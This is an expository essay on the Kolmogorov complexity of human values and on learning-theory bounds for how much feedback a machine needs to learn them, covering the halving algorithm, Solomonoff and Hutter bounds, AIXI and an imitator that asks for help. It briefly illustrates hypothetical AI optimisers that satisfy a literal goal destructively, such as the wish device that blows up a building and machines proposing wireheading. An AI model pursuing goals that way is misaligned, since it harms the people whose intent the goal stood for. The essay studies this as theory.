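# The Kolmogorov complexity of human values and the feedback needed to specify them

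## What it means to count the bits in human values

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it became the foundation of algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that treats information as program length. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) have applied the measure to human values, asking how long a program would have to be to rank possible futures as people would. The length matters because either programmers must write those bits in or the machine must extract them from evidence about people.

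Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose main author on this subject is the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example in its entry *Complexity of value*. A programmer tries to teach a machine what counts as worthwhile happiness. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living inside a simulation. The programmer then has to say that people want true beliefs and real friends, and the machine asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. The entry calls this a very bad example but says it may still give the right intuition, which is that worthwhile happiness has high Kolmogorov complexity if the series of corrections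 is long and no short rule generates it.

### Values as a program

Let V be a value function, a computable rule that either takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good it is by human standards, or takes two descriptions and returns the one people would prefer. A description is a finite string of bits, such as a record of what happens to everyone in some possible future. For the case where V returns real numbers, *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that approximates it to any desired precision.

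The definition assumes that a computer could follow the rule and that there is only one rule. The first assumption is easy to defend for a single person. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that a brain is not infinitely complicated, so some finite message describes every judgement it would make. The second assumption is a simplification, because people disagree with each other and a person's own judgements can change from day to day.

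For a string x, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the complexity as

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, but a program for it needs only the pattern and the count, and the count takes about 20 bits. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

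Value functions behave the same way. Suppose outcomes arrive as lists of atoms and their positions. If V prefers whichever outcome contains more diamond, its program needs only a definition of the diamond lattice and a counter, which might take a page of code. Now suppose V covers just 1,000 pairs of outcomes, and a coin toss decided which outcome it prefers in each pair. No rule generates the tosses, so the program has to list them, and K(V) is about 1,000 bits.

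Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an input. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The sequence is about as complex as the image, but a program that is given one copy of the image needs only a few bits to repeat it. Similarly, let y be the table of 1,000 coin-toss verdicts with every verdict reversed. K(V|y) is tiny because a short program can flip each entry back. A file can therefore hold nearly all the information in V even though every verdict in it is wrong.

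### What the number depends on

Changing the reference computer shifts K by at most a constant. Universal computers can simulate one another, so a program for one machine runs on another once a fixed string of instructions is placed before it (Bennett, 1994, *Complexity in the Universe*). The length of that string does not depend on x, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states the same theorem for conditional complexity, where the constant does not depend on y either. But the theorem does not limit the size of the constant. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however complex, somebody could design a machine on which its complexity is 1, by building the string into the hardware. They respond by admitting only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concede that nobody has agreed on one. The choice of machine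 also affects practical measurements. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the lengths of real programs using a Python interpreter with all its libraries as the machine, so library code does not count towards a program's length. For human values, a gap between a thousand bits and a billion should remain under any reasonable choice of machine, but one between 1,000 and 1,200 may not.

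No general procedure computes K. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why in *Information is complexity*, a Plus magazine article. His argument is related to Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that nobody can specify in a given number of words. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the second program would be far shorter than a million bits, and no program that short can print that string.

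We can still find upper bounds, because K(x) cannot exceed the length of any program that outputs x. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Chaitin's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, shows that any fixed, consistent set of axioms has a limit L such that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, although nearly all strings do. So nobody will prove that human values take a billion bits. Nobody has written a program for V either, so even the upper bounds are based on things that presumably contain V, such as a brain. Every figure for the size of human values is either an upper bound of that kind or a guess.

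K also ignores running time, which could matter enormously for values. Arbital describes a hypothetical Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with about 100 states that picks out human values by rerunning evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one is fairly similar to humanity. The instruction table of a two-symbol machine that size fits in under 2,000 bits, so K(V) is tiny if such a machine exists. Arbital excludes this case because the computation is unrealistic and because of what it would do to the minds inside it.

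The program may also need more than 2,000 bits, because it has to include a test for "similar to humanity", and that test gets longer the more human values depend on chance. Bennett makes a related point about genomes. A sizable part of a genome's capacity records what he calls "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that might as well have gone the other way. An organism's Kolmogorov complexity comes from these accidents rather than from its intricate organisation. By the same reasoning, K(V) measures what is arbitrary in human values, so an elaborate part of morality that follows from a few simple premises adds almost nothing to it.

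One way to bring running time into the measure is Leonid Levin's, which Rathmanner and Hutter give as

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }.

Because Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, a computation of 10^45 steps adds only about 150 bits, and the evolution machine would still count as a short description. A hard cap on computation would rule it out. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a version of K that admits only programs that finish within a set number of steps and a set amount of memory. As those limits rise, its value falls towards K. For a machine that people might build, the capped length is the relevant one, and it could be far greater than K(V). Bennett calls the property behind this gap logical depth. A deep object, such as the fossil he gives as an example, may have a short description, but producing the object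 from that description takes a long computation. If human values are deep in this sense, K(V) badly understates how much information a practical designer has to supply.

Allowing some error lowers the number of bits again. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task at performance δ as the length of the shortest program whose average score on the task is at least δ. They adapt the idea from algorithmic rate-distortion theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of things close to a target, and they note that 90% accuracy may take far less information than 100%. As a toy example, suppose V consists of 1,000 verdicts, and the rule "prefer the outcome with more happiness" gets all but 100 randomly scattered ones right. The rule alone is enough for 90% accuracy, but an exact program also needs the positions of the 100 exceptions, which take about 464 bits to specify because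 there are so many ways to choose 100 places out of 1,000.

An average score depends on the sample of outcomes used to measure it, however, and a powerful optimiser does not act on a typical sample. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that brings about whichever outcome scores highest on a formula. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner enters the mother's distance from the building's centre as the formula. Greater distance means greater safety in ordinary rescues, but the device blows up the gas main and hurls her body into the air. Fragility is the question of how much value is destroyed by such small gaps between a formula and what people want. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares these gaps to getting only nine of the ten digits of a phone number right.

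### The complexity-of-value thesis

Arbital's thesis is that no simple goal, written directly into an AI, would lead it to do acceptably good things. The formal version, which allows for both time and error, is that relative to feasible and acceptable ways of building AI, no reliably knowable specification of low algorithmic complexity achieves *enough* of the possible value. This goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal, including making paperclips. Orthogonality alone would not make a benevolent machine hard to specify if good goals were barely longer to write down than bad ones.

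One part of the thesis, intrinsic complexity, is that what people want consists of many independent facts. The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, love, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to Arbital, the claim that freedom matters only because it makes people happy holds only for an agent with little power, which might find that a bit more freedom is the easiest way to get a bit more happiness. An agent with great power and no concern for freedom would instead fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Reductions of this kind tend to fail once someone looks for another way to achieve the supposed end.

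The other part, incompressibility, is the claim that attempts to reduce the list to one principle, as Jeremy Bentham tried with pleasure, will keep failing. Arbital gives a counting argument for this. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−10) − 1 programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. Arbital gives 1 in 1,024 as the fraction of strings that can be shortened from 1,000 *bytes* to 990, but that saves 80 bits, and the correct fraction is below 1 in 10^23. The error makes the argument look much weaker than it is.

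The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, which V was not. Rathmanner and Hutter stress how much structure ordinary data contain, which is why compression software works. The counting argument can establish where the burden of proof lies for someone with no idea how values arose, but it cannot show that V resists compression. The many failed attempts to reduce values to something simpler, and the untidy history of the brain, are better support. Even so, much of the apparent variety in what people want could be habit that they would discard on reflection, leaving something simpler. According to Arbital, the thesis cannot be established definitely without first settling a metaethics, a theory of what makes a value judgement correct.

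Arbital also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses and updating on evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and spot rivals, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. If values have no comparable core, good behaviour on three kinds of moral problem gives little assurance about a fourth, and this matters more to the thesis than how many bits it takes to specify values.

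The thesis does not apply to what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, in which the designer specifies a way of finding out what people want. Examples are a machine that asks about ambiguous cases as it learns from labelled data, and coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The entry compares writing a formula for worthwhile happiness to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats. The comparison is fair, and programmers did get machines to recognise cats by training them on labelled pictures. In the discussion below the entry, one commenter doubts that the degree of complexity matters for policy. The commenter argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody should irrevocably commit to a concrete specification soon. The reply is that the difficulty arises even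 with modest requests, such as having an AI paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

K(V) is the length of the shortest program that specifies human values themselves, which differs from K(J), where J is the human judging process with all its mistakes. Many people favour an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it and hesitate when they hear that 10% die. A program for J has to reproduce that inconsistency, while a program for V presumably should not. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a finite message that covers every judgement a person would make. Read literally, that description is about K(J).

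Up to small terms, K(V) ≤ K(J) + K(V|J), where K(V|J) is the length of the shortest rule that recovers the values V from the judgements J by removing the mistakes. If that rule is short, V cannot be much more complex than J, and it may be far simpler. But the rule needs a normative assumption about which parts of behaviour express values and which are errors. According to Arbital, no one knows a simple function that takes observations of people and returns their true values.

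K(V|y) is the complexity of V given y, where y is everything a learner already knows. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to give a learner background knowledge: measure complexity conditional on it, which suits a partial hypothesis, or place it before the data, which suits earlier observations. The conditional length is never greater than K(V), since a program can ignore y. Frankena's list shows how large the difference might be. In English it takes about 600 characters, or roughly 5,000 bits at eight bits a character. Only someone who already knows what "friendship" and "just" mean could use this description, because a program for a bare computer would also have to include the definitions.

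In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to say that its point is about what a superintelligent machine has to *want*, and that he had never argued such a machine would be unable to predict or understand human values. A machine that predicts people well has much of J in its y, so K(V|y) may be small. Somebody still has to supply the remaining bits, and even a few missing bits can matter a great deal. With the reversed table of 1,000 verdicts, the only missing instruction was to flip each entry, but a learner without it would get every verdict wrong.

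## How a learner's mistakes are limited by the length of the right hypothesis

A machine has to learn from evidence any part of a value function that programmers do not write into it, and it will make mistakes while it learns. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error in a learner's predictions, and later work turned this into a limit on the number of wrong guesses. Both limits depend on the length of the correct hypothesis.

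The learner repeatedly predicts how a person will answer a question, such as which of two outcomes is better. After each prediction, it sees the person's actual answer and adjusts the weight it gives to each hypothesis. A hypothesis is a rule that takes a question and returns an answer, or a probability for each possible answer.

### Twenty bits and twenty mistakes

Suppose the learner considers 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, and knows that one of them is always right. It takes 20 bits to name one. For each question, the learner predicts the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give, then sees the real answer and discards every hypothesis that got the question wrong. If the learner's prediction was wrong, most of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, so it discards at least half of them. After 20 mistakes, only the right hypothesis can be left, so the learner makes at most 20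 mistakes.

Computer scientists call this the halving algorithm, which *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits to Barzdin in 1972 and Littlestone in 1988. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that the algorithm makes at most log2|M| mistakes for a class M with |M| hypotheses.

The argument also works when the weights are unequal. The total weight starts at 1, each mistake removes at least half of what remains, and the total can never fall below w, the prior weight of the right hypothesis. The learner therefore makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. If the right hypothesis starts with an eighth of the weight, the learner makes at most three mistakes, however many other hypotheses there are. Under a universal prior, w is about 2^-K, so the bound is about K mistakes even though the class is infinite.

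The limit applies to the total number of mistakes over the whole future, but it does not determine when they happen. If all million hypotheses agree on the first million questions, the learner answers every one correctly, discards no hypotheses, and may still make all 20 mistakes afterwards. A machine could predict people's everyday choices for years without learning anything about the unusual choices on which the remaining hypotheses differ. Guarantees about a particular prediction are much weaker. Rathmanner and Hutter give one for the nth symbol of a computable sequence, but it contains a constant that depends on the sequence's complexity, so it guarantees very little for complex sequences.

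### Learning from inconsistent answers

The halving algorithm fails when people sometimes contradict themselves, because one inconsistent answer would permanently eliminate the right hypothesis. Hypotheses that assign probabilities to answers avoid this problem. If each hypothesis gives 75% probability to the answer it predicts, a different answer cuts its weight by a factor of three relative to a hypothesis that predicted that answer, but later answers can restore the lost weight. The learner predicts with the mixture ξ, the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each hypothesis.

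Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, starts from a simple fact about this mixture. Let μ be the process that really generates the answers. For any run of answers x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

because ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w · μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. If w is 2^-20, the mixture gives whatever people answer at least a millionth of the probability that μ gives it.

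Taking logarithms, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w). The probability of a run of answers is the product of the probabilities of the successive answers, so this logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each question. The average of the sum over the answers that μ generates is the total relative entropy H, a measure of how much more the answers surprise the learner than they would surprise someone who knew μ. Hence

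H ≤ ln(1/w) ≈ K ln 2.

This is a fixed budget for all time, and the learner uses some of it whenever its probabilities differ from the true ones.

It remains to turn surprise into error. For a yes-or-no question, let y be the true probability of "yes" and z the learner's. A standard inequality states that 2(y − z)² is at most the relative entropy for that question. Adding up over all questions gives Solomonoff's bound:

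expected total of (y − z)² ≤ H/2 ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K,

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. When there are more than two possible answers, Hutter adds the squared errors for all of them and shows that the total is at most H. With two answers this is the same result, since every error appears twice. For a truth with a weight of 2^-20 the total in Solomonoff's bound is at most 6.9. The learner's probability can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on no more than about 690 questions, on average, however many it faces.

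### From probabilities to wrong guesses

Solomonoff's bound alone does not limit the number of wrong guesses. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a case that the bound does not rule out. Suppose a predictor that knows μ errs on question n with probability about 1/n², and the learner errs with probability about 1/n. The squared differences between these probabilities add up to a finite number, as the bound requires. The informed predictor makes a finite number of errors, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner would go on making errors forever.

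Hutter's error theorem rules this out. Let E be the expected number of errors that the informed predictor makes over the questions so far, always choosing the likelier answer. A learner that always chooses the answer ξ favours makes at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

more errors than that.

Hutter proves this for any finite number of possible answers, but a short argument covers yes-or-no questions. The learner can do worse than the informed predictor only on questions where they choose differently. If the likelier answer to such a question has true probability (1 + x)/2, choosing the other answer adds x to the chance of an error. The learner gave the likelier answer a probability of at most 1/2, so it was off by at least x/2, which uses up at least x²/2 of the budget H. The sum of x² over these questions is therefore at most 2H.

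Let N be the expected number of these questions and X the total excess, the sum of the x's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives X² ≤ 2HN. The informed predictor errs on each of these questions with probability (1 − x)/2, so its expected number of errors on them is (N − X)/2. This is at most E, so N ≤ 2E + X. Substituting gives X² ≤ 2H(2E + X), and solving the quadratic for X gives the theorem.

If people answer without noise, E is zero and the limit is 2H, or about 1.39K. The halving argument gives a limit of K in the same case, so the theorem is a little loose there. With noise, the excess grows only as the square root of E, and it shrinks towards zero as a share of all answers.

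### A worked case

Suppose K is 8 × 10^8 bits, or 100 megabytes, which is one of the rough guesses discussed below for the size of human values. H is then at most 5.5 × 10^8. Suppose also that people contradict even the best possible prediction a quarter of the time, so that E is n/4 after n answers.

After a million answers the theorem allows up to 1.1 billion excess errors, which is uninformative because the learner has made only a million predictions. Tossing a coin gives an excess error rate of 25%, because a coin is wrong half the time, and the bound falls to that level only after about 1.3 × 10^10 answers. To guarantee an excess error rate of 1%, so that the learner is wrong 26% of the time instead of 25%, we need H + √(nH + H²) = 0.01n. This gives n = 10,200H, or about 5.7 × 10^12 answers, which is roughly 700 from every person alive.

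This figure depends on a strange worst case. The excess is as large as the theorem allows only if people are unanimous on about half the questions and split about 51 to 49 on the rest, and the learner always chooses the slightly less popular answer on the split questions, where errors matter least.

Suppose instead that people split 75 to 25 on every question. The learner then picks the less common answer only if its probability is off by at least 0.25, which uses up at least 1/8 of a unit of H. This can happen at most 8H times on average, and each time adds 0.5 to the expected number of errors. The expected excess is therefore at most 4H, or 2.2 × 10^9 errors, so the expected excess error rate is guaranteed to be no more than 1% after about 2.2 × 10^11 answers.

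| Answers seen | Limit on the excess error rate, any mix of questions | Limit if people split 75 to 25 on every question |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | uninformative | uninformative |
| 1.3 × 10^10 | 25% | 17% |
| 2.2 × 10^11 | 5.3% | 1% |
| 5.7 × 10^12 | 1% | 0.04% |

A learner may predict well even when the upper bound is uninformative. The same argument limits the mixture's total extra surprise relative to every hypothesis in the class, not only the true one, and some of the others are short. Suppose a crude rule of 1,000 bits predicts people fairly well. The mixture's total extra surprise relative to that rule is never more than 1,000 ln 2, or 693. Over a million answers, that is less than 0.0007 per answer, so the learner's probabilities are on average nearly as good as the crude rule's. How well the learner does after a million answers depends mostly on how good the short approximations to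 human judgement are, which K does not measure.

### Targets that force the full number of mistakes

For some classes, the learner cannot guarantee fewer than log2|M| mistakes. Hutter mentions a combinatorial argument for this, and a small example shows how it can work. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions and the class contains every possible list of 20 answers, which makes 2^20 hypotheses. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the lists gives the opposite answer every time, so every learner that does not guess at random has some target on which it makes 20 mistakes. Random guessing only reduces this to 10 on average. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the underlying reason, which is that a yes-or-no answer can teach the learner at most one bit.

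But a large class does not always force many mistakes. Suppose there are 2^20 questions and, under each hypothesis, the answer to exactly one of them is "yes". This class also has 2^20 members, yet a learner that keeps predicting "no" makes only one mistake, which identifies the right hypothesis.

These cases differ in their Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the deepest tree of questions in which each answer determines the next question and every path of answers fits some hypothesis. The dimension is 20 for the class of lists and 1 for the class with a single "yes". *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) restates Littlestone's theorem that the best deterministic learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case.

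For human values, K is an upper limit on the number of mistakes, but the number a good learner can't avoid depends on how the facts are structured. If values consist of many independent facts, as Arbital's thesis claims, they are more like the class of lists, and the learner may have to get each fact wrong before learning it.

### What the guarantees require

All of these results except the comparison with the crude rule assume realizability, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. With a universal prior, this requires only that some computable process generates people's answers, which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as a very weak assumption. A practical learner considers a much smaller class of hypotheses, which may well not include the true process. If it doesn't, the halving algorithm can discard every hypothesis.

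Methods that reduce a hypothesis's weight instead of discarding it still give a guarantee, but only relative to the best hypothesis in the class. After T answers, according to *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019), one such method makes at most

√(½ ln|M| · (T − log2|M|)) + log2|M|

more errors on average than the best hypothesis. For a class of 2^20 hypotheses and 10,000 answers this is about 283. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no method can guarantee less than √(dT/8), where d is the Littlestone dimension, which comes to about 158 for the class of lists. An excess that keeps growing with T is therefore unavoidable without realizability. The more serious loss is that the best hypothesis in the class may itself be bad. If none of the candidates captures what people mean by friendship, a learner that matches the best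 of them will not capture it either.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) avoid the assumption by comparing Solomonoff's predictor with its rivals instead of with the truth. They give the predictor all the information already available and prove that a rival can beat it only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data.

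The mistake limits also assume that the learner sees the true answer after every prediction. If answers arrive in batches of 100 instead, the 20-bit learner can make the same mistake 100 times before it finds out, so the limit rises from 20 to 2,000. If it never sees the answers to some kind of question, it can repeat a mistake forever. This is a danger for a learner that acts or chooses its own questions, because its choices affect which answers it sees.

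The hardest condition to meet is unlimited computation. If a class has one hypothesis for each string of 8 × 10^8 bits, the number of hypotheses is about 240 million digits long, and no machine can check them one by one. The universal mixture is worse because no program can compute it exactly. No computable learner can keep its mistakes finite on every computable target, because for any program that always produces a prediction, a second program can run the first and give the opposite answer. The second program is only slightly longer than the first, so its complexity is finite, yet the first program predicts every one of its answers wrong.

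Practical learners therefore have to rely on an extra assumption or a known structure. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) obtains an efficient version of Solomonoff's predictor by assuming that a feasible method exists for estimating complexity under a time limit. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm exploits the structure of rules of the form "yes if any of these features is present". If ten features out of a million matter, it makes on the order of 200 mistakes, and it never has to list the hypotheses, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* explains. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for human values.

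Another option is to approximate the mixture, for instance with a neural network. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor that is at most η bits worse than the ideal mixture, averaged over data drawn from the mixture. They show that its total squared error can be on the order of K + η · 2^K for infinitely many processes.

The construction takes a run of answers to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q and replaces the N predictions after it with coin tosses. The average loss is at most qN bits because the run has only probability q under the mixture. But if the real process produces that run, the learner guesses blindly N times. With q = 2^-20 and η = 0.01, N can be over 10,000.

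Averaged over all processes according to the prior, the extra error is at most η ln 2, which is harmless. But human judgement is a single process, and if its description is long, a universal prior gives it very little weight, so good average performance is weak evidence that the learner predicts people well. Li and Teng's analysis suggests a partial remedy. If designers devote a share λ of the training data to an important family of tasks, the approximation penalty on that family is of order η/λ, however rare the family was before. Designers can do this for human judgement, although the guarantee is an average over the family they choose.

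### Which process K describes

K in these theorems is the complexity of μ, the process that generates answers when given questions, and need not include the complexity of the questions. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple but any realistic description of which films exist would be enormous. If the learner treats questions and answers as one long sequence to predict, the classical bound includes the complexity of both. They show that the learner's total error on the answers can then grow without limit, though very slowly, for some sequences of questions, even when the right answer is always "no". If the learner takes the questions as given, its total error on noiseless answers is at most k ln 2 plus a constant for any sequence of questions,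 where k is the length of the answering rule. Chernov and colleagues note that Solomonoff's bound for noisy answers also holds unchanged when the questions are given.

What the learner already knows can lower the limit. Chernov and colleagues prove that after the learner has seen some data, its future error depends on the complexity of μ given that data, plus a smaller term. For a sequence that repeats one complex image, the original bound allows millions of errors, but a learner that has seen one copy has almost nothing left to learn. Human answers reveal their source far more slowly, at no more than one bit per yes-or-no question, but a learner that has seen other evidence about people may already know much of μ before it asks any questions.

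μ is the judging process J, including its mistakes, so it also differs from V. If people apply V but slip at random a quarter of the time, then μ is V plus a noise rate, and the two complexities are nearly equal. But if tired people choose whichever answer is longer, μ takes only a few bits to describe, and the learner would soon stop making mistakes without having learned anything about V. In the theorems, a mistake is any prediction that differs from the person's answer, even when the prediction is correct according to V and the person slipped.

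## What changes when the learner acts and chooses its questions

A machine that acts usually gets less information than the predictors above, which are shown the right answer every time. It is shown only the result of the action it took, which can raise the limit on its mistakes from about K to about 2^K.

Suppose each of the 2^20 hypotheses is a possible 20-digit binary code for a lock. Someone who can ask yes-or-no questions about the code, such as whether its first digit is 1, needs only 20 questions, one for each digit. If they can only try codes and hear "right" or "wrong", they may fail 1,048,575 times, or about half that on average. The first "wrong" rules out about one code in a million and gives about a millionth of a bit of information. With a 60-digit code and one try per second, the search would take about 18 billion years on average.

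### Why trial and error can cost 2^K mistakes

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) derived an exponential limit for an idealised agent, later known as AIXI. The agent weights every computable environment by its description length and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In one test case, it guesses the next bit of a computable sequence and receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

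An ordinary predictor loses at least half the remaining weight with each mistake because its probabilities for "0" and "1" add up to 1. The agent instead compares the probabilities of a reward for guessing 0 and for guessing 1. These need not add up to 1, because most of the weight may lie on programs that predict no reward either way. Hutter could show only that the programs predicting a reward for the favoured guess have at least as much total weight as those predicting a reward for the correct guess. The latter include the true program, so their weight is at least about 2^-K. Each mistake therefore removes at least about 2^-K from a total that starts at 1, which allows about 2^K mistakes.

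Hutter had a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that the number of mistakes in this guessing game has a limit proportional to K, partly because he could not construct a sequence that forced more. The conjecture is reasonable, since with two possible answers a missing reward reveals the right one. Seven years later, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* repeated the conjecture, still without a proof.

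Another example in the 2000 paper rules out any such limit for agents in general. Only one of N actions earns a reward, and some environment in the class puts it on the last action the agent tries, whatever order the agent chooses. Naming the rewarded action takes about K bits, so N is about 2^K, and no limit that depends on K alone can be lower than that. On the class with a single "yes" among 2^20 questions, a predictor can make only one mistake, but an agent that earns a reward only by finding the "yes" may need about a million tries.

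Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, later proved a more general result, a limit on the number of poor steps in finite classes of deterministic environments. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to environments that involve chance and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent carries out the plan on which two of its remaining hypotheses disagree most about the expected reward, and drops a hypothesis once the rewards stray too far from its predictions. With N hypotheses, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the best policy grows no faster than N log² N.

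Lattimore and colleagues also describe a class of environments with N actions, one slightly better than the others, where every agent needs a number of steps proportional to N. If N is 2^K, no agent can avoid taking exponentially many steps in K in the worst case. No finite limit covers every member of the class of all computable environments. Neither paper proves the limit that Hutter hoped for in the guessing game.

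Many classes of hypotheses are far easier to learn than the worst case. Lattimore and colleagues note that for worlds with a fixed number of states, the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of states, but the experience needed to learn such a world grows at most quadratically. This is because one observation counts against many hypotheses at once. The lock also becomes easy to open if it shows how many digits are right, because the learner can then find the code in about 20 tries by changing one digit at a time.

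The number of available actions matters too. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that is told only whether its chosen action matched an expert's. Over T rounds with A possible actions, its excess errors are at most on the order of √(A · T · log|M|), where |M| is the number of hypotheses. With ten actions, a million rounds and 2^20 hypotheses, the bound is about 12,000, ignoring constants. The learner therefore needs a manageable amount of right-or-wrong feedback when it has few options. It needs a very large amount when the action is a whole plan, many things have to be right at once, and the person says only whether the plan is acceptable.

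### Teaching by example and teaching by reward

An agent needs much less feedback if someone shows it what to do. Hutter's 2000 paper compares teaching by example with teaching by reward, using a relation R, such as the pairing of objects with their properties. In teaching by example, the teacher presents correct pairs, as a parent does by pointing and saying "this is a tree", whereas in teaching by reward, the teacher asks questions and says only whether each answer was right.

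Each example can carry many bits, so the learner may acquire R in far fewer than K(R) steps. It then needs rewards only to learn to answer questions as the examples do, and the program for that is short however complex R is. If the teacher gives only rewards, they must carry all K(R) bits. With yes-or-no rewards this takes at least K(R) steps, and usually many more, because a beginner is nearly always wrong and each additional "wrong" carries very little information.

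Hutter gives the example of a chess program, which receives at most one bit per game if it is told only whether it won. A record of one strong player's 40 moves, each chosen from about 30 legal ones, can carry up to about 200 bits. Hutter presents this comparison as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Examples of human behaviour would also teach the learner J rather than V.

Knowledge from any other source also helps an agent more than it helps a predictor. Knowing one more bit in advance lowers the predictor's limit of K mistakes by one, but it halves the agent's limit of 2^K. Hutter notes that an exponential limit can become useful in this way. If early observations leave only ten bits of the environment unknown, the agent's limit from then on is about 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor, however large K was at the start.

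### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner that copies a human demonstrator and decides when to ask for help. Earlier guarantees for imitation covered environments that restart, such as a simulator that supplies a new car after each crash, but this learner gets no restarts.

The imitator keeps a set of weighted hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected hypothesis assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

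Suppose one of the two top hypotheses gives "left" a probability of 70% and "right" 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. If the hypotheses agreed completely, it would never ask.

Let q be the probability that the imitator asks at a given step, |A| the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that

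expected total of q³ ≤ |A| α^-3 (24/w + 12).

The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. The limit depends on w more strongly than the formula suggests, because the choice of α depends on w too. The probability that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, so α should be a few orders of magnitude below w. If α is a fixed fraction of w, α^-3 grows as 1/w³ and the whole limit grows as 1/w⁴, which is about 2^(4K) under a universal prior. For the 20-bit class with two actions and α = w/100, the limit is about 6 × 10^31.

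The imitator did far better than this in a toy test, in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability that the client wants a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. A client leaves if the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

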